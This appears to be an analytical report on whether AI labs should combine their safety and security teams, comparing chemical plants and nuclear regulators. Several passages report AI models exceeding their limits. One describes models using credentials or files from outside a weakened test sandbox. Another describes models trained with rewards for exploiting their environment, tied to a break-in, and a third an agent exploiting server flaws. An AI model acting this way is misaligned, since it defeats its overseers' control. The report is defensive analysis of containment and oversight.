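Two teams could plausibly leave this gap between them, but a competent security department could close it alone by treating the AI tool like any other powerful program. Segal lists an overly broad permission to deploy software among the conventional steps, and this is a familiar security problem with a known solution.

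The best example of an event that needs both security and safety staff is a model using credentials or files it was not given. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

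In a log, a model using a password nobody gave it looks much like a thief using a stolen one. The security team would cancel the password, while the people who trained the model would want to know whether it had misunderstood the limits or ignored them. If the alert goes only to the security team, the lab may replace the password and then release a model that will do the same thing.

Merging the departments would move the boundary inside one department, where these cases would be no easier to classify and two teams could still leave a case to each other. A simpler solution is to make one named person responsible for every unclear case until somebody else accepts it.

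That person needs authority over both functions, at least in an emergency, because the right response may be to cut off a network and stop a training run on the same night. Two department heads may not have time to negotiate. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

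### Treating a model as an insider

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should handle AI models as they handle employees with access to important systems. He reasons that any capable actor with such access can, even without malice, make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

When defenders limit what a model can do, they don't have to know whether a fault, an aim it picked up in training, or a hacker is behind its behavior. A model with no way to send files out of the company can't send them in any of these cases, so it matters much less whether an event counts as safety or security.

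Most of the methods Nadella recommends are old: giving each actor an identity, limiting what it can do, recording its actions and containing it. The controls have to sit outside the model. This follows a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Nadella also wants companies to use more than one model for important work, and never to let a model verify its own results. He is wary of relying on one model to watch another, because the company may not understand either.

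He repeated the argument in Sydney in November, saying that every model and agent needs its own permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, connected the speech with a report by Google's threat intelligence group about an AI agent that read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed and broke into a server without human direction. If outside attackers also use agents, a lab may be able to use some of the same detection methods against intruders and its own models.

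There is a strong argument for security and safety teams to share systems. Suppose a lab has one set of permissions for staff and another for AI agents, and different people maintain them. An employee who isn't allowed to copy the model weights might have an AI assistant that is allowed to. A single register of everyone and everything with access to the weights would make this easier to spot, and it makes sense for one team to maintain it.

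But that team can serve both departments without governing either. Neely points out that a bank does not let an analyst sign for its money just because the analyst is brilliant. Different people judge how able someone is and decide what they may do. At a lab, this would mean that the people who measure a model's abilities should not also grant it access. Nadella's rule that no model should verify its own work rests on a similar idea. The comparison with human insiders supports shared tools, but also some separation between the people who use them.

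### Why a model misbehaves

Defences built for human insiders can stop a model from using a password, but they don't show why it tried or how to train it not to. Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and acknowledges that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. A company that buys access to a finished model may have to accept this limitation, but a lab can do something about the cause because it trains the model.

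In the Hugging Face break-in, better isolation could have kept OpenAI's models off the internet. But someone had to examine the training to find out that agents in an earlier run had sometimes received rewards for exploiting their environment.

Models also differ from employees in ways that matter for security. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters many people, but there is little reason to expect it to deter a model. A lab may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same flaw, whereas a company's employees rarely all turn dishonest in the same way at once. A rule that two workers must approve a dangerous action is therefore much weaker if both are copies of one model. But a lab can also put a model through the same situation a thousand times, change its training and try again. Someone trained only in conventional security might not think of this, because it can't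 be done with an employee under suspicion.

Microsoft is also working on how its models behave, and in September 2026 it published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The code focuses on human control and should guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A model that obeyed the second rule would leave outside credentials alone even if it could reach them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models will follow it.

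Containment and training work best together. Suppose a lab blocks nine out of ten attempts to use credentials or files from outside a sandbox. If a model tries in 39% of scenarios, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests, it succeeds in 3.9%. A model that tries in only 3.1% of scenarios would succeed less often than that even without blocking, and in only 0.31% with it. This assumes that the blocking works equally well on both models, but a more capable model might be better at finding routes the lab has left open.

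To get both benefits, alignment researchers need to see security alerts, and security staff need to know which models tend to behave badly. This takes regular cooperation and some shared records, but the two groups don't have to do each other's jobs. Qi and colleagues note that safety work often requires understanding how a system affects society, while security work requires practice in thinking like an attacker. They want people managing AI risks to use both kinds of expertise, which a lab could do with two departments.

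The arguments for a single authority therefore support giving one executive the power to divide money between the two functions and take charge of emergencies that involve both, much more strongly than they support merging the staff. That executive could leave the two departments as they are, but would need to understand both fields well enough to know when either department was wrong.

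## When do safety and security measures conflict in industrial plants?

An executive who ran both safety and security at an AI lab would have to settle cases where a measure that helps one harms the other. Engineers at chemical plants, pipelines and factories face such cases too, and researchers have studied them since the early 1990s. Their work explains fairly well where the conflicts come from, and better design can remove some of them. It gives weaker guidance on how to organise the analysis, because few researchers have tried their methods on a large working plant.

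### The system that shuts a plant down

A chemical plant usually has two sets of controllers. The control system runs the process by reading temperatures, pressures and flows and adjusting pumps and valves to keep those readings in range. The safety system does nothing most of the time, but it shuts the plant down if the pressure in a tank passes a fixed limit, whatever the control system is doing.

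Keeping a plant's control system separate from its safety system makes it unlikely that both will fail together. Suppose the control system lets the pressure rise to a dangerous level once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, an explosion should happen about once in 10,000 years. But an intruder who can reach both systems can raise the pressure and disable the safety system on the same day, so the failures are no longer independent and the estimate doesn't apply.

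According to *Safety and security*, in the trade publication Control Global, an attack on the control system should cause a shutdown at worst, as long as the safety system works and the intruder hasn't also reached it, but an attack on the safety system could lead directly to a catastrophe. Plants once isolated their safety systems completely, but many now connect them to control systems that have links to the outside world.

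In 2017 intruders used such a connection at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved from the company's office network to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, then loaded malware, later named Triton, onto the controllers. A physical key switch on the controllers could have blocked the reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported that the attack was discovered when a check between redundant processors failed and the controllers shut the plant down.

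The safety controllers at the Saudi plant were separate machines, but the separation gave little protection once the intruders could reach them over the network. The plant was also lucky that the malware failed a check meant to catch faults, since more careful attackers might have written malware that passed it. Operators can read data from a safety system through a one-way link, which lets readings out but no commands in, though engineers still need some way to update the controllers.

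Some manufacturers now sell products that combine the control system and the safety system in one physical unit with shared resources, promising greater efficiency. *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security* (2022) recommends strict separation and argues against buying these products, especially for critical national infrastructure, because sharing resources can create both safety hazards and security vulnerabilities. The paper relies partly on historical analogies, so it doesn't settle how much risk these products add, but the reasoning is sound. For example, a faulty power supply in a combined unit could disable both systems even without an attack.

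Safety and security engineers should therefore agree on separating the two systems. This doesn't require different departments, because one department could be responsible for both sets of controllers and still make sure that no single fault, password or network connection can disable both.

### Four ways in which measures can interact

Interactions between safety and security are usually classified into four relations: dependence, reinforcement, conflict and independence. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, credit this classification to 2010 work by Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou. Both also contributed to *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015), which later researchers often cite for the classification.

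Safety and security measures can depend on each other. A safety system cannot protect a plant from an accident if an attacker has altered the sensor readings it uses, as Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos (2020) point out in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*. An uncontrolled disaster also weakens a site's defences and gives opportunists a chance to steal.

Safety and security measures reinforce each other when the same work serves both purposes. For example, engineers can search a plant's event logs for signs of both attacks and coming accidents. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ban on bringing portable storage devices into a data centre, which makes it harder to steal data and also prevents physical failures caused by tampering.

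Safety and security conflict when a measure that reduces the risk of accidents increases the risk of attacks, or vice versa. A login screen in front of a safety-critical function keeps intruders out, but it delays an operator who needs that function in an emergency. Other measures are independent, affecting only one of these risks. Explosion-proof equipment, for instance, does not affect who can read the plant's confidential production data.

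These relations describe particular measures in a particular design, so nobody can say in general whether safety and security conflict. The literature is also a poor guide to how often they do, because the number of published conflicts may reflect what researchers chose to look for. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers mostly study cases where one harms the other and rarely analyse how they help each other. They also study the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse.

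### A door that loses power

The standard example of a conflict is a door with an electric lock. The designer has to decide what happens when the power fails. If the door stays locked, it may trap people in a fire, and if it unlocks, anyone can walk in.

Some invented numbers show why this is hard to settle by calculation. Suppose that a door that stays locked causes 0.005 expected deaths a year, because a fire will occasionally coincide with a power cut. Suppose also that an intruder who got in through an unlocked door would sabotage the plant and kill 50 people. If *p* is the yearly chance of such an intrusion, the two designs are equally dangerous when

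$$50p = 0.005, \qquad p = 0.0001 .$$

The break-even chance of an intrusion is 1 in 10,000 a year. The door should lock if the true figure is 1 in 3,000 and open if it is 1 in 30,000. Nobody could distinguish between these rates using one plant's own history. Even at exactly 1 in 10,000, a plant would have a 5% probability of no intrusions in 30,000 years of operation. A company with 20 similar plants would need 1,500 years to collect that much evidence.

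The evidence would not be worth much by then, because attackers change their behaviour. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, note that safety engineers usually treat the likelihood of a failure and its consequences as independent, but an attack with larger consequences may attract more determined attackers. In the door example, *p* may therefore depend on the 50 deaths. It may also depend on the design, since an intruder who knows the door opens when the power fails can cut the power. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, describe a similar trick, setting off a fire alarm to release a lock.

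Comparing worst cases would avoid estimating *p*. But under that approach, if a fire could trap fewer than 50 people, the door would stay locked however rare intruders were, which is hard to defend to the people inside.

A better solution is a door with a mechanical push bar on the inside, which lets people leave without power while the outside stays locked. Firefighters may still lose time getting in. If that delay causes 0.0002 expected deaths a year, the push-bar door is safer than an unlocked one if the chance of intrusion is above 1 in 250,000. The designer still can't estimate that chance precisely, but the decision now depends on it less heavily.

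The conflict seemed unavoidable because the original question treated the door as either open or locked for everyone. When Kolb and colleagues wrote the example in Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems, they required the door to open during a fire and stay shut during a burglary. Both rules could hold only if a fire and a burglary never happened at the same time, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. The push bar splits the question of whether the door is open into whether people can get out and whether they can get in.

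A door that is locked from the outside but opens from the inside doesn't remove every problem. An employee can let an accomplice in, or prop the door open on a hot day. Sometimes the people who need to get in and the people who must be kept out are both outside. Sun and colleagues mention a European luxury car that unlocks its doors after rolling over in an accident, which helps rescuers but could also help thieves. Nuclear plants have a similar problem, because barriers against intruders can also slow down emergency crews.

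### Conflicts over software and emergencies

Many conflicts are about procedures, which are harder to redesign than a door. Menon and Vidalis list the places where ordinary good practice in safety and in security is likely to clash, from the first design to the response after an incident. These are some of them:

| Decision | Usual safety practice | Usual security practice |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch | Check first that the changed system is still safe | Install patches continually as new threats appear |
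| Updating development tools | Change as little as possible while building the system | Keep the tools up to date, because attackers can exploit old versions |
| Choosing backup equipment | Use several different designs, so that one fault does not disable them all | Avoid complicated supply chains, which give attackers more ways in |
| Encrypting messages | Encrypt only if the benefit justifies the extra complexity | Encrypt sensitive data as a matter of course |
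| Timing a calculation | Make the longest possible running time predictable | Add random delays, so that attackers cannot work out a secret key from the timing |
| Handling a compromised machine | Bring the whole plant to a safe state first | Isolate the machine and examine it |
| Watching an incident develop | Stop the harm as soon as possible | Sometimes let the attack continue, to protect something more valuable or learn about the attacker |

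Menon and Vidalis caution that the clashes listed will not arise in every system. Some are also easier to deal with than others. A design team may have months to decide whether random delays are acceptable, and can test the result. If an intruder has taken over a cooling controller, the people on duty have minutes to decide whether to disconnect it, which could stop the intruder but also cause an accident. They need to know beforehand which machines they can safely cut off and who can give the order.

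For conflicts that design can't remove, Menon and Vidalis recommend defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failing does not bring down the whole system. Engineers settle the conflict in favour of safety or security, then add a layer to make up for the harm to the other. For example, a plant that has to test a patch for two weeks before installing it could switch off remote access to the unpatched machine in the meantime. The advice is sensible, but Menon and Vidalis had not yet tested it in a case study. Each extra layer also makes the system more complex, which safety engineers try to avoid.

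Li and Hankin worked through a hypothetical patch in more detail. They imagined a pipeline with a pump and a valve, each run by its own local controller. If a sensor detects abnormal pressure, the pump has to stop and the valve has to close. The pipeline has two ways to do this:

1. Normally, the pump's controller passes the alarm to a control centre, which orders both controllers to shut down.
2. If that link fails, the pump's controller stops the pump by itself and tells the valve's controller to close the valve.

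Suppose an attacker jams the link to the control centre. As a backup, the pump's controller can still tell a second controller to close the valve. Then someone installs a security patch on the link between the two controllers, and the patch accidentally blocks their messages, so the backup fails too.

Li and Hankin score each situation by counting the requirements it meets and subtracting the dangerous conditions it contains. The patch raises the security score from −3 to −2 and lowers the safety score from 1 to 0, so their program reports a conflict. The scores are useful for detecting a conflict but not for deciding what to do about it, because every requirement counts equally. Securing one link appears to be worth as much as being able to shut down the pipeline. They planned to add weights later.

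After the patch, the pipeline could still have shut down normally as long as its link to the control centre worked, so its operators might not have noticed that the backup was gone until an attack. A security team that tested only whether the patch closed the vulnerability would have reported success. To find the fault, someone had to know that the plant's emergency shutdown relied on the link to the control centre.

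### One analysis or two

Engineers can search for such conflicts in two ways. In a unified analysis, they use one method for both accidents and attacks and produce one list of requirements. In an integrated analysis, safety and security teams use separate methods but plan in advance when to compare results. Sun and colleagues report that researchers have not settled on either one.

The main argument against full unification comes from Eames and Moffett's *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (1999), as summarised by Li and Hankin. A unified method has to describe risks very abstractly to cover both fields, and it merges their requirements into one list with no contradictions, which hides the conflicts. Eames and Moffett preferred separate assessments with cross-references, so that a conflict would appear as a disagreement between two documents.

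If a single list requires a door to unlock when the power fails, a manager cannot tell from it that security staff wanted the door to stay locked, or why they were overruled. If there are two lists and they disagree, the manager knows there is a decision to make.

But Eames and Moffett also cautioned against complete separation, using the requirements for an air traffic control system to show what goes wrong when two groups work independently. The groups described the same system with different models and recorded their findings in different formats, which made the results hard to reconcile. An integrated analysis therefore needs some common basis, such as a shared description of the system, even if the methods stay separate.

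The methods differ for good reasons. Safety engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one, and security engineers draw similar attack trees. Kolb and colleagues point out that the two kinds of tree combine probabilities differently. Suppose a valve can fail in two independent ways, with probabilities of 20% and 10%. In a fault tree the chance that it fails is

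$$0.20 + 0.10 - (0.20 \times 0.10) = 0.28 .$$

If the same figures are an attacker's chances of success by two routes, an attack tree gives 20%, because it assumes the attacker will pick the better route. Someone who merges the two trees has to choose the right rule at each point where the branches meet, or the result will be wrong.

Some merged trees don't distinguish failures from attacks, so engineers can keep using their existing software. Kolb and colleagues concede that it may not matter to a plant whether a failure or an attack caused a disruption. However, these trees can't show how improving safety affects security.

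The argument for bringing safety and security closer together is that separate teams miss risks. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues note in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that industry has separate standards for safety and security, and that different teams and authorities often handle the two. A product certified as safe can still be open to hackers who could cause an accident. Safety standards take about ten years to revise, so they are slow to address this gap.

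Hänninen and colleagues studied vehicles being developed to move material in an underground mine. Operators above ground could drive some of them remotely, so work could resume after blasting while the air was still too dangerous for people. A conventional analysis looks at each vehicle by itself and considers only failures and foreseeable misuse. The researchers also considered deliberate misuse and the network connections, and "quite easily" found hazards that the conventional method had missed.

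They did this without unifying the two fields. Safety and security staff would describe the system together and rate all the hazards on the safety standard's scale, so that the vehicles could still be certified. But they would also record whether each hazard came from a failure or an attack, because the remedies may come from different standards. This was a preliminary exercise by people testing their own proposal, and they did not compare it with a fully unified method. It still shows that safety engineers can overlook accidents that start with an attack, even when the hazards are not hard to find.

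*Two sides of the same coin* (2022) recommends more than an exchange of documents. It traces many disagreements between safety and security to deeper tensions, such as the one between transparency and confidentiality, and proposes "tension venues" where people can discuss these openly and look for new solutions. Such a meeting might have produced the push-bar door. Separate safety and security departments could hold these meetings just as well as a merged department could, provided that people from both have to attend.

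There is little evidence from real plants about which approach works better. Kavallieratos and colleagues reviewed 68 methods for analysing safety and security together. But when Kolb and colleagues compared 14 kinds of model in 2021, they found no large case studies covering both, although there are many for each separately. The largest combined tree had 24 logic gates, far fewer than a full model of a chemical plant would need. They concluded that the interactions between safety and security were "still ill-understood".

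Later work has changed little. Sun and colleagues (2024) found in a survey that only a few methods try to resolve conflicts, while several others merely claim to help. One of the more developed methods had been tested on a single model of a chemical plant. Sun and colleagues also cite a study that found two of the leading approaches about equally thorough for similar effort, which gives a plant no strong reason to choose one over the other. In a thesis on industrial risk management, Bhosale (2026) writes that current methods still treat safety and security separately and depend on slow manual assessments.

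*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents software tools for analyzing safety and security together. The developers tried the tools on a small four-rotor drone and asked experts for their opinions at a workshop. The experts found the approach relevant, but most of them knew more about safety than security, and the developers acknowledge that they may have missed important security problems as a result. A merged department could have the same weakness if most of its staff came from one field. It would nominally analyze both subjects but might not notice the problems it had missed in the other field.

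### A security patch at an AI lab

AI labs also have to change software they have already tested. Suppose a lab has spent two weeks testing a new model and plans to release it on Monday. On Friday its security staff learn that a flaw in the software that runs the model could let an intruder copy the weights. A patch takes an hour to install, but it also changes how the software passes long documents to the model and how the model calls other programs.

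The safety tests, run on the old version, may have shown that the model refuses dangerous requests and stays within its permissions, but some of those results might not hold after the patch. If the lab waits two weeks to repeat all the tests, it leaves the weights exposed, and attackers may need only hours to exploit a known flaw. If it installs the patch and releases the model on Monday, it is relying on test results from the old version.

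As with the door, the lab has more than two options. It can install the patch immediately and postpone the release. Staff who need the model over the weekend can use it with its access to other programs switched off, which makes up for some of the missing tests. The patch does not change the weights, so the lab can probably keep results such as those on the model's knowledge of chemistry, and first repeat the tests that involve long documents or other programs.

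To do this, the lab needs a record of which safety tests depend on which pieces of software. Safety staff, who know what they tested, and security staff, who know what the patch changes, have to compile it together before they need it. They also have to agree who can delay a release at short notice. Without the record, that person has to either repeat two weeks of tests or guess which results still hold.

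## How do nuclear regulators and operators combine the two?

Nuclear plants also have to check whether a change made for security undoes something that safety depends on. Unlike AI labs, they have decades of official advice on who should be in charge of safety and security. Much of it comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that publishes safety standards and security guidance. Its advisers recommend that each plant put both under a single management. They also see advantages in each country having a single regulator for both, but the argument for that is weaker.

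### One management at the plant

In 2010 a group of experts convened by the IAEA recommended that final responsibility for safety and security at a plant belong to "a single, unified management structure". They reasoned that someone has to balance safety against security, and that staff have to act together in an emergency.

The same feature of a nuclear plant often serves both safety and security, with no trade-off between them. The containment, a thick shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, keeps radioactive material in after an accident and also keeps attackers out. Backup equipment serves both too, because if a plant can safely lose one set of pumps, a saboteur has to destroy several.

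But barriers that delay attackers until the police arrive can also delay a fire crew. The areas guards need to be able to shoot across may contain equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Heavy fortification can make it harder for maintenance staff to reach the machines they have to inspect. A manager responsible for both security and safety has a reason to check what a stray bullet would hit, while one responsible only for security might be satisfied that the guards have a clear shot.

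In an attack, guards may want to seal off a room that operators need to enter to keep the reactor cool. The experts therefore want one command centre and one chain of decision-making. Even police or soldiers who come to help should normally consult the operator before they act on the site. The plant should decide in advance which situations would leave no time to consult.

This is a merger at the executive level. The experts expected security staff to still come mostly from the police and the military, and managers to consult specialists in both fields constantly. Canada's arrangement is typical, according to the IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024). Its operators commonly put security and emergency planning under one vice-president, who reports to the chief nuclear officer, while the head of each station is responsible for how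 the station uses its security staff. The chief nuclear officer is close to what an AI lab would need, an executive below the chief executive with authority over both functions.

Security staff also need safety staff to tell them what to protect. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023) explains that in a complex plant, only safety experts can identify the equipment whose sabotage would release radioactive material. Security experts then mark out "vital areas" around this equipment and add extra protection. AI labs similarly use tests of a model's capabilities to decide how well to guard its weights.

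The safety analysis needs some reworking before security staff can rely on it, because it leaves out accidents that are extremely unlikely to happen by chance. The IAEA's 2024 report suggests that safety experts review these exclusions to help their security colleagues identify more ways the plant could be attacked.

WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from an association of western European nuclear regulators, recommends that each operator have independent internal checks of both safety and security, with a clear mandate from top management. The people who do these checks still work for the operator, so they cannot replace a regulator.

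WENRA's second recommendation is that staff treat an event as "cause agnostic", assuming neither an accident nor an attack until they know what started it. A single chain of command makes this easier because nobody has to decide which department should handle the event before responding. The cause of the Hugging Face break-in was also unclear at first.

### One regulator or two

The IAEA's 2010 report is more cautious about regulators. It says many countries see advantages in having one regulator for both fields, which helps keep the two sets of rules compatible. If a country has two regulators, it needs a formal way for them to consult each other and coordinate.

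According to a 2023 IAEA report, the number of single regulators for safety and security was increasing. It lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Sweden as having one regulator, and France and Australia as having two. The report does not explain why countries chose either arrangement, but the history of some of these regulators suggests a few reasons.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to license a nuclear plant. The law requires it to consider the health and safety of the public and the "common defense and security", so one body has to judge both before a plant can operate.

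Japan set up its Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident, mainly to take regulation away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power and to bring together duties spread across the government. In 2021 the authority barred the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from moving nuclear fuel, which kept it from restarting, although two of its reactors had passed their safety review in 2017. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and faulty intrusion detectors had not been properly repaired. A separate security regulator could have done the same if it had the power to stop a plant, so the case is better evidence for giving regulators strong powers than for combining safety and security in one body.

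Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation oversees both safety and security, and has drawn on its safety work to regulate security. When it wrote new principles for judging security in 2017, it modelled them on its established safety principles, departing from them only where necessary. Operators could often meet the new expectations by extending their existing safety arrangements. The office also has a team trained in both radiation protection and subjects such as blast effects, which checks whether operators have identified the right vital areas.

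Even so, the British regulator has found some conflicts hard to resolve. It expects plants to rehearse for cyberattacks, but a simulated attack on a live control system is risky and could breach the plant's licence. The regulator's safety and security inspectors have been working with cyber specialists on a method for deciding what a plant can safely test.

France leaves the security of civilian nuclear sites to the ministry responsible for energy, while an independent authority regulates safety. It kept this division when it merged the safety authority with its main technical institute in January 2025. A plausible reason to divide them is that security depends on intelligence, police and sometimes soldiers, which the government controls, whereas a safety regulator should be able to resist pressure from ministers. A single regulator for both still depends on those other agencies. In Hungary,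 which has one, the national police help to judge whether a plant's response forces are adequate.

Hungary also keeps much of its safety and security work separate within a single regulator. A nuclear plant there needs an operating licence and a separate licence for physical protection, and all the sections concerned have to agree before the regulator issues either one. At nuclear plants, each inspector checks either safety or security, because the regulator considers these sites too complex for one person to inspect both. A single inspector covers both only at low-risk sites and small users of radioactive material. Safety and security inspectors jointly inspect computer systems and emergency response.

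Putting safety and security staff in one organisation does not guarantee that they will talk to each other. At a 2018 IAEA meeting of 64 countries in Vienna, some participants said that people can work in isolation within one regulator as well as across several. The IAEA's 2024 report likewise says that a regulator with separate safety and security groups still needs a way to coordinate them.

The same report warns that an organisation led mainly by one discipline may favour that discipline when allocating money and making decisions. Yet it lists as a good practice one organisation's decision to put physical protection under its safety division, which reported directly to the chief executive. Reviewers thought this gave physical protection enough authority. Both judgements could be right, since a small security team may gain influence by joining a powerful division and later lose out when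 that division has to make cuts.

The IAEA's advisers disagree about how far to merge safety and security. The 2023 report says that separate safety and security cultures were once useful, but recommends moving towards one integrated culture. The 2024 report says that the two cultures cannot be merged and should complement each other. It adds that disagreement between separate organisations has some value, because it can expose underlying problems if it is managed well.

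The IAEA has not fully merged its own safety standards and security guidance either. A joint task force set up in 2009 outlined a long-term plan to combine them under one commission. According to the IAEA's 2023 report, that had not happened, and the two series still had separate committees and mostly different approval processes. The report recommends a common glossary because the existing ones define some terms differently. An AI lab could likewise agree on common definitions before deciding whether to merge departments.

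### How American plants check planned changes

An American rule requires plant operators to look for conflicts between safety and security before they change anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the rule, 10 CFR 73.58, in 2009, as part of a revision of its security requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As issued, it works like this:

1. Someone proposes a change to the plant, its operating conditions or its security. The rule covers both planned work and work that comes up unexpectedly. Examples include new equipment, maintenance, different procedures, restrictions on who can enter an area, and new assignments for guards.
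2. Before making the change, the operator assesses whether it could harm safety, security or the site's emergency plan.
3. If the operator finds a possible conflict, it tells the staff concerned.
4. The operator then takes steps to prevent or make up for the harm, so that the plant continues to meet its safety and security requirements.

Suppose electricians want to cut the power to part of a building for eight hours to replace a worn switch. The repair improves safety, but according to the IAEA's 2010 report, cutting the power for maintenance can affect surveillance systems. The security manager decides to post two guards and put up a temporary barrier where the cameras will be off. Someone then has to check that decision for safety, because guards and a barrier in a narrow corridor could slow down an operator who has to reach a pump.

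Temporary changes matter because an attacker may be waiting for one. The IAEA's 2024 report mentions a new electrical conduit that leaves a gap in a barrier, and construction machinery that an intruder could use. Staff who manage safety changes may miss such problems if they know little about security. The report recommends a formal process, and suggests that even a checklist that clearly mentions security can prevent an oversight. WENRA goes further and wants safety and security staff to work together at every stage of a modification, from design onwards.

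An operator can follow the American rule with separate safety and security departments or a merged one. A merged department could still break the rule if staff working on one kind of risk didn't consider the other. The rule does not rank either above the other. When a conflict is unavoidable, the IAEA's 2010 report advises choosing the option that minimises the overall risk to the public. The report acknowledges that it is difficult to apply probabilities to security, so managers have to rely heavily on judgement.

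A lab could adopt this kind of check without reorganising. For example, before staff changed the software that runs a model, they would have to record whether the change could expose the weights, weaken the model's refusals or give the model access to something new. The main difficulty is that a lab may change its software many times a day, while nuclear plants change slowly. The lab would probably have to automate most of the checks and save joint review for changes to a short list of important systems.

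### What the advice is based on

None of the IAEA and WENRA reports discussed here compares accidents, break-ins or inspection results under one regulator and under two. The IAEA describes the guidance in its 2024 report as expert opinion, not a consensus of its member states. The report's five national case studies are from Canada, Hungary, Pakistan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each country has a single regulator, whose staff contributed to the report. The Canadian study concludes that having safety and security in one organisation improves communication, but gives no measurements.

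Participants at the 2018 meeting also cautioned the IAEA that their views were not a consensus, and some countries intended to keep their existing arrangements. Those countries may have good reasons or simply prefer what they know.

Disasters are too rare for counting them to settle whether one regulator or two is safer. Suppose that poor coordination causes a serious release once in 5,000 years of reactor operation under two regulators, and half as often under one. A country with 57 reactors, about as many as France has, accumulates 1,140 reactor-years in two decades. It should expect about 0.23 such releases under two regulators and 0.11 under one, so it would most likely see none either way. Countries also differ in their reactors, their enemies and how strictly they enforce rules, and any of these could matter more than the number of regulators.

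Smaller failures would be more informative. Researchers could count how often a security change blocked an emergency route, or how long regulators took to resolve contradictory requirements. But much of this information is confidential. It may be easier to learn from an organisation that changed its structure, as the US Energy Department did when it merged its safety and security offices.

The advice on plant management is easier to accept without such data, because contradictory orders from two people during an attack are obviously dangerous, and a plant can test its chain of command by rehearsing an attack. The main arguments for a single regulator are convenience and consistent rules, but two regulators can also provide both if they cooperate well.

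### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

The government, not the operator, decides how strong an attacker a nuclear plant must withstand, usually by setting a design basis threat. This is a description of the attackers that covers details such as their number, weapons, explosives and help from insiders, according to the IAEA's 2023 report. The government has intelligence that the operator lacks, and it can change the description when the danger changes. If a force stronger than the one described attacks, the government has to help defend the plant or retake it. For accidents, the operator works out what the plant must survive and the regulator reviews the result.

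AI labs largely choose for themselves which attackers to prepare for. An executive in charge of both safety and security at a lab could therefore save money by assuming a weaker attacker, which a nuclear plant manager cannot do. Anthropic's decision to drop sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was setting its own requirements. A lab that copied the nuclear industry's single management without an outside body to decide which attackers it must prepare for would lack one of the main limits on that management's power.

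The nuclear industry also had a well-developed safety system before it gave security the same attention. The IAEA's founding statute, approved in 1956, made safety standards part of its work. Its first recommendations on physical protection appeared in 1972, and its series of security guidance began only in 2006. In 2010 its advisers still considered security rules for power plants far less developed than safety rules. Combining the two has therefore often meant using methods for security that had worked for safety, as Britain did with its security principles.

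At an AI lab, security is the older field. Companies have protected passwords, networks and secret files for decades and have established standards for doing so, while methods for finding and correcting misalignment are new and unreliable. A lab that followed Britain's example and built its rules on the more mature field would start with computer security. Those rules would help it limit what a model can reach, but not find out why a model misbehaves.

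## What happened when the US Energy Department merged its safety and security offices?

The US Energy Department maintains nuclear weapons, runs research laboratories and cleans up contaminated sites. It is unusual among federal agencies in regulating the safety of its own nuclear facilities, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. AI labs similarly do most of their own checking. In 2006 the department merged its safety and security offices, and in 2014 it split the merged office, but divided the work differently than before.

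Three groups share responsibility for safety at the department's sites. Contractors run the sites. Programme offices for weapons, research and clean-up oversee the contractors and must also get the work done on time and within budget. A separate office checks both, and the merger changed this office.

### The merger of 2006

Before the merger, the Office of Environment, Safety and Health wrote and enforced safety rules and studied workers' health. The Office of Security and Safety Performance Assurance was mainly a security office and wrote security rules, but it also inspected safety. The energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, dissolved both on 30 August 2006 with a memo, *Establishment of the Office of Health, Safety and Security*. The new office, known as HSS, reported directly to the secretary's office. Glenn Podonsky, who had run the security office, led it.

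The Department of Energy (2006) explained its reasons in a plan. It wanted the two fields to share expertise, stop duplicating each other's work and weigh safety risks against security risks. For example, it was considering weapons operated remotely and vaults that would use carbon dioxide to deter intruders, and both could hurt its own staff. It was also planning an elite guard force, whose harder training would cause more injuries. The department also expected the new team that fined contractors for security violations to learn from the more experienced team that fined them for nuclear safety violations.

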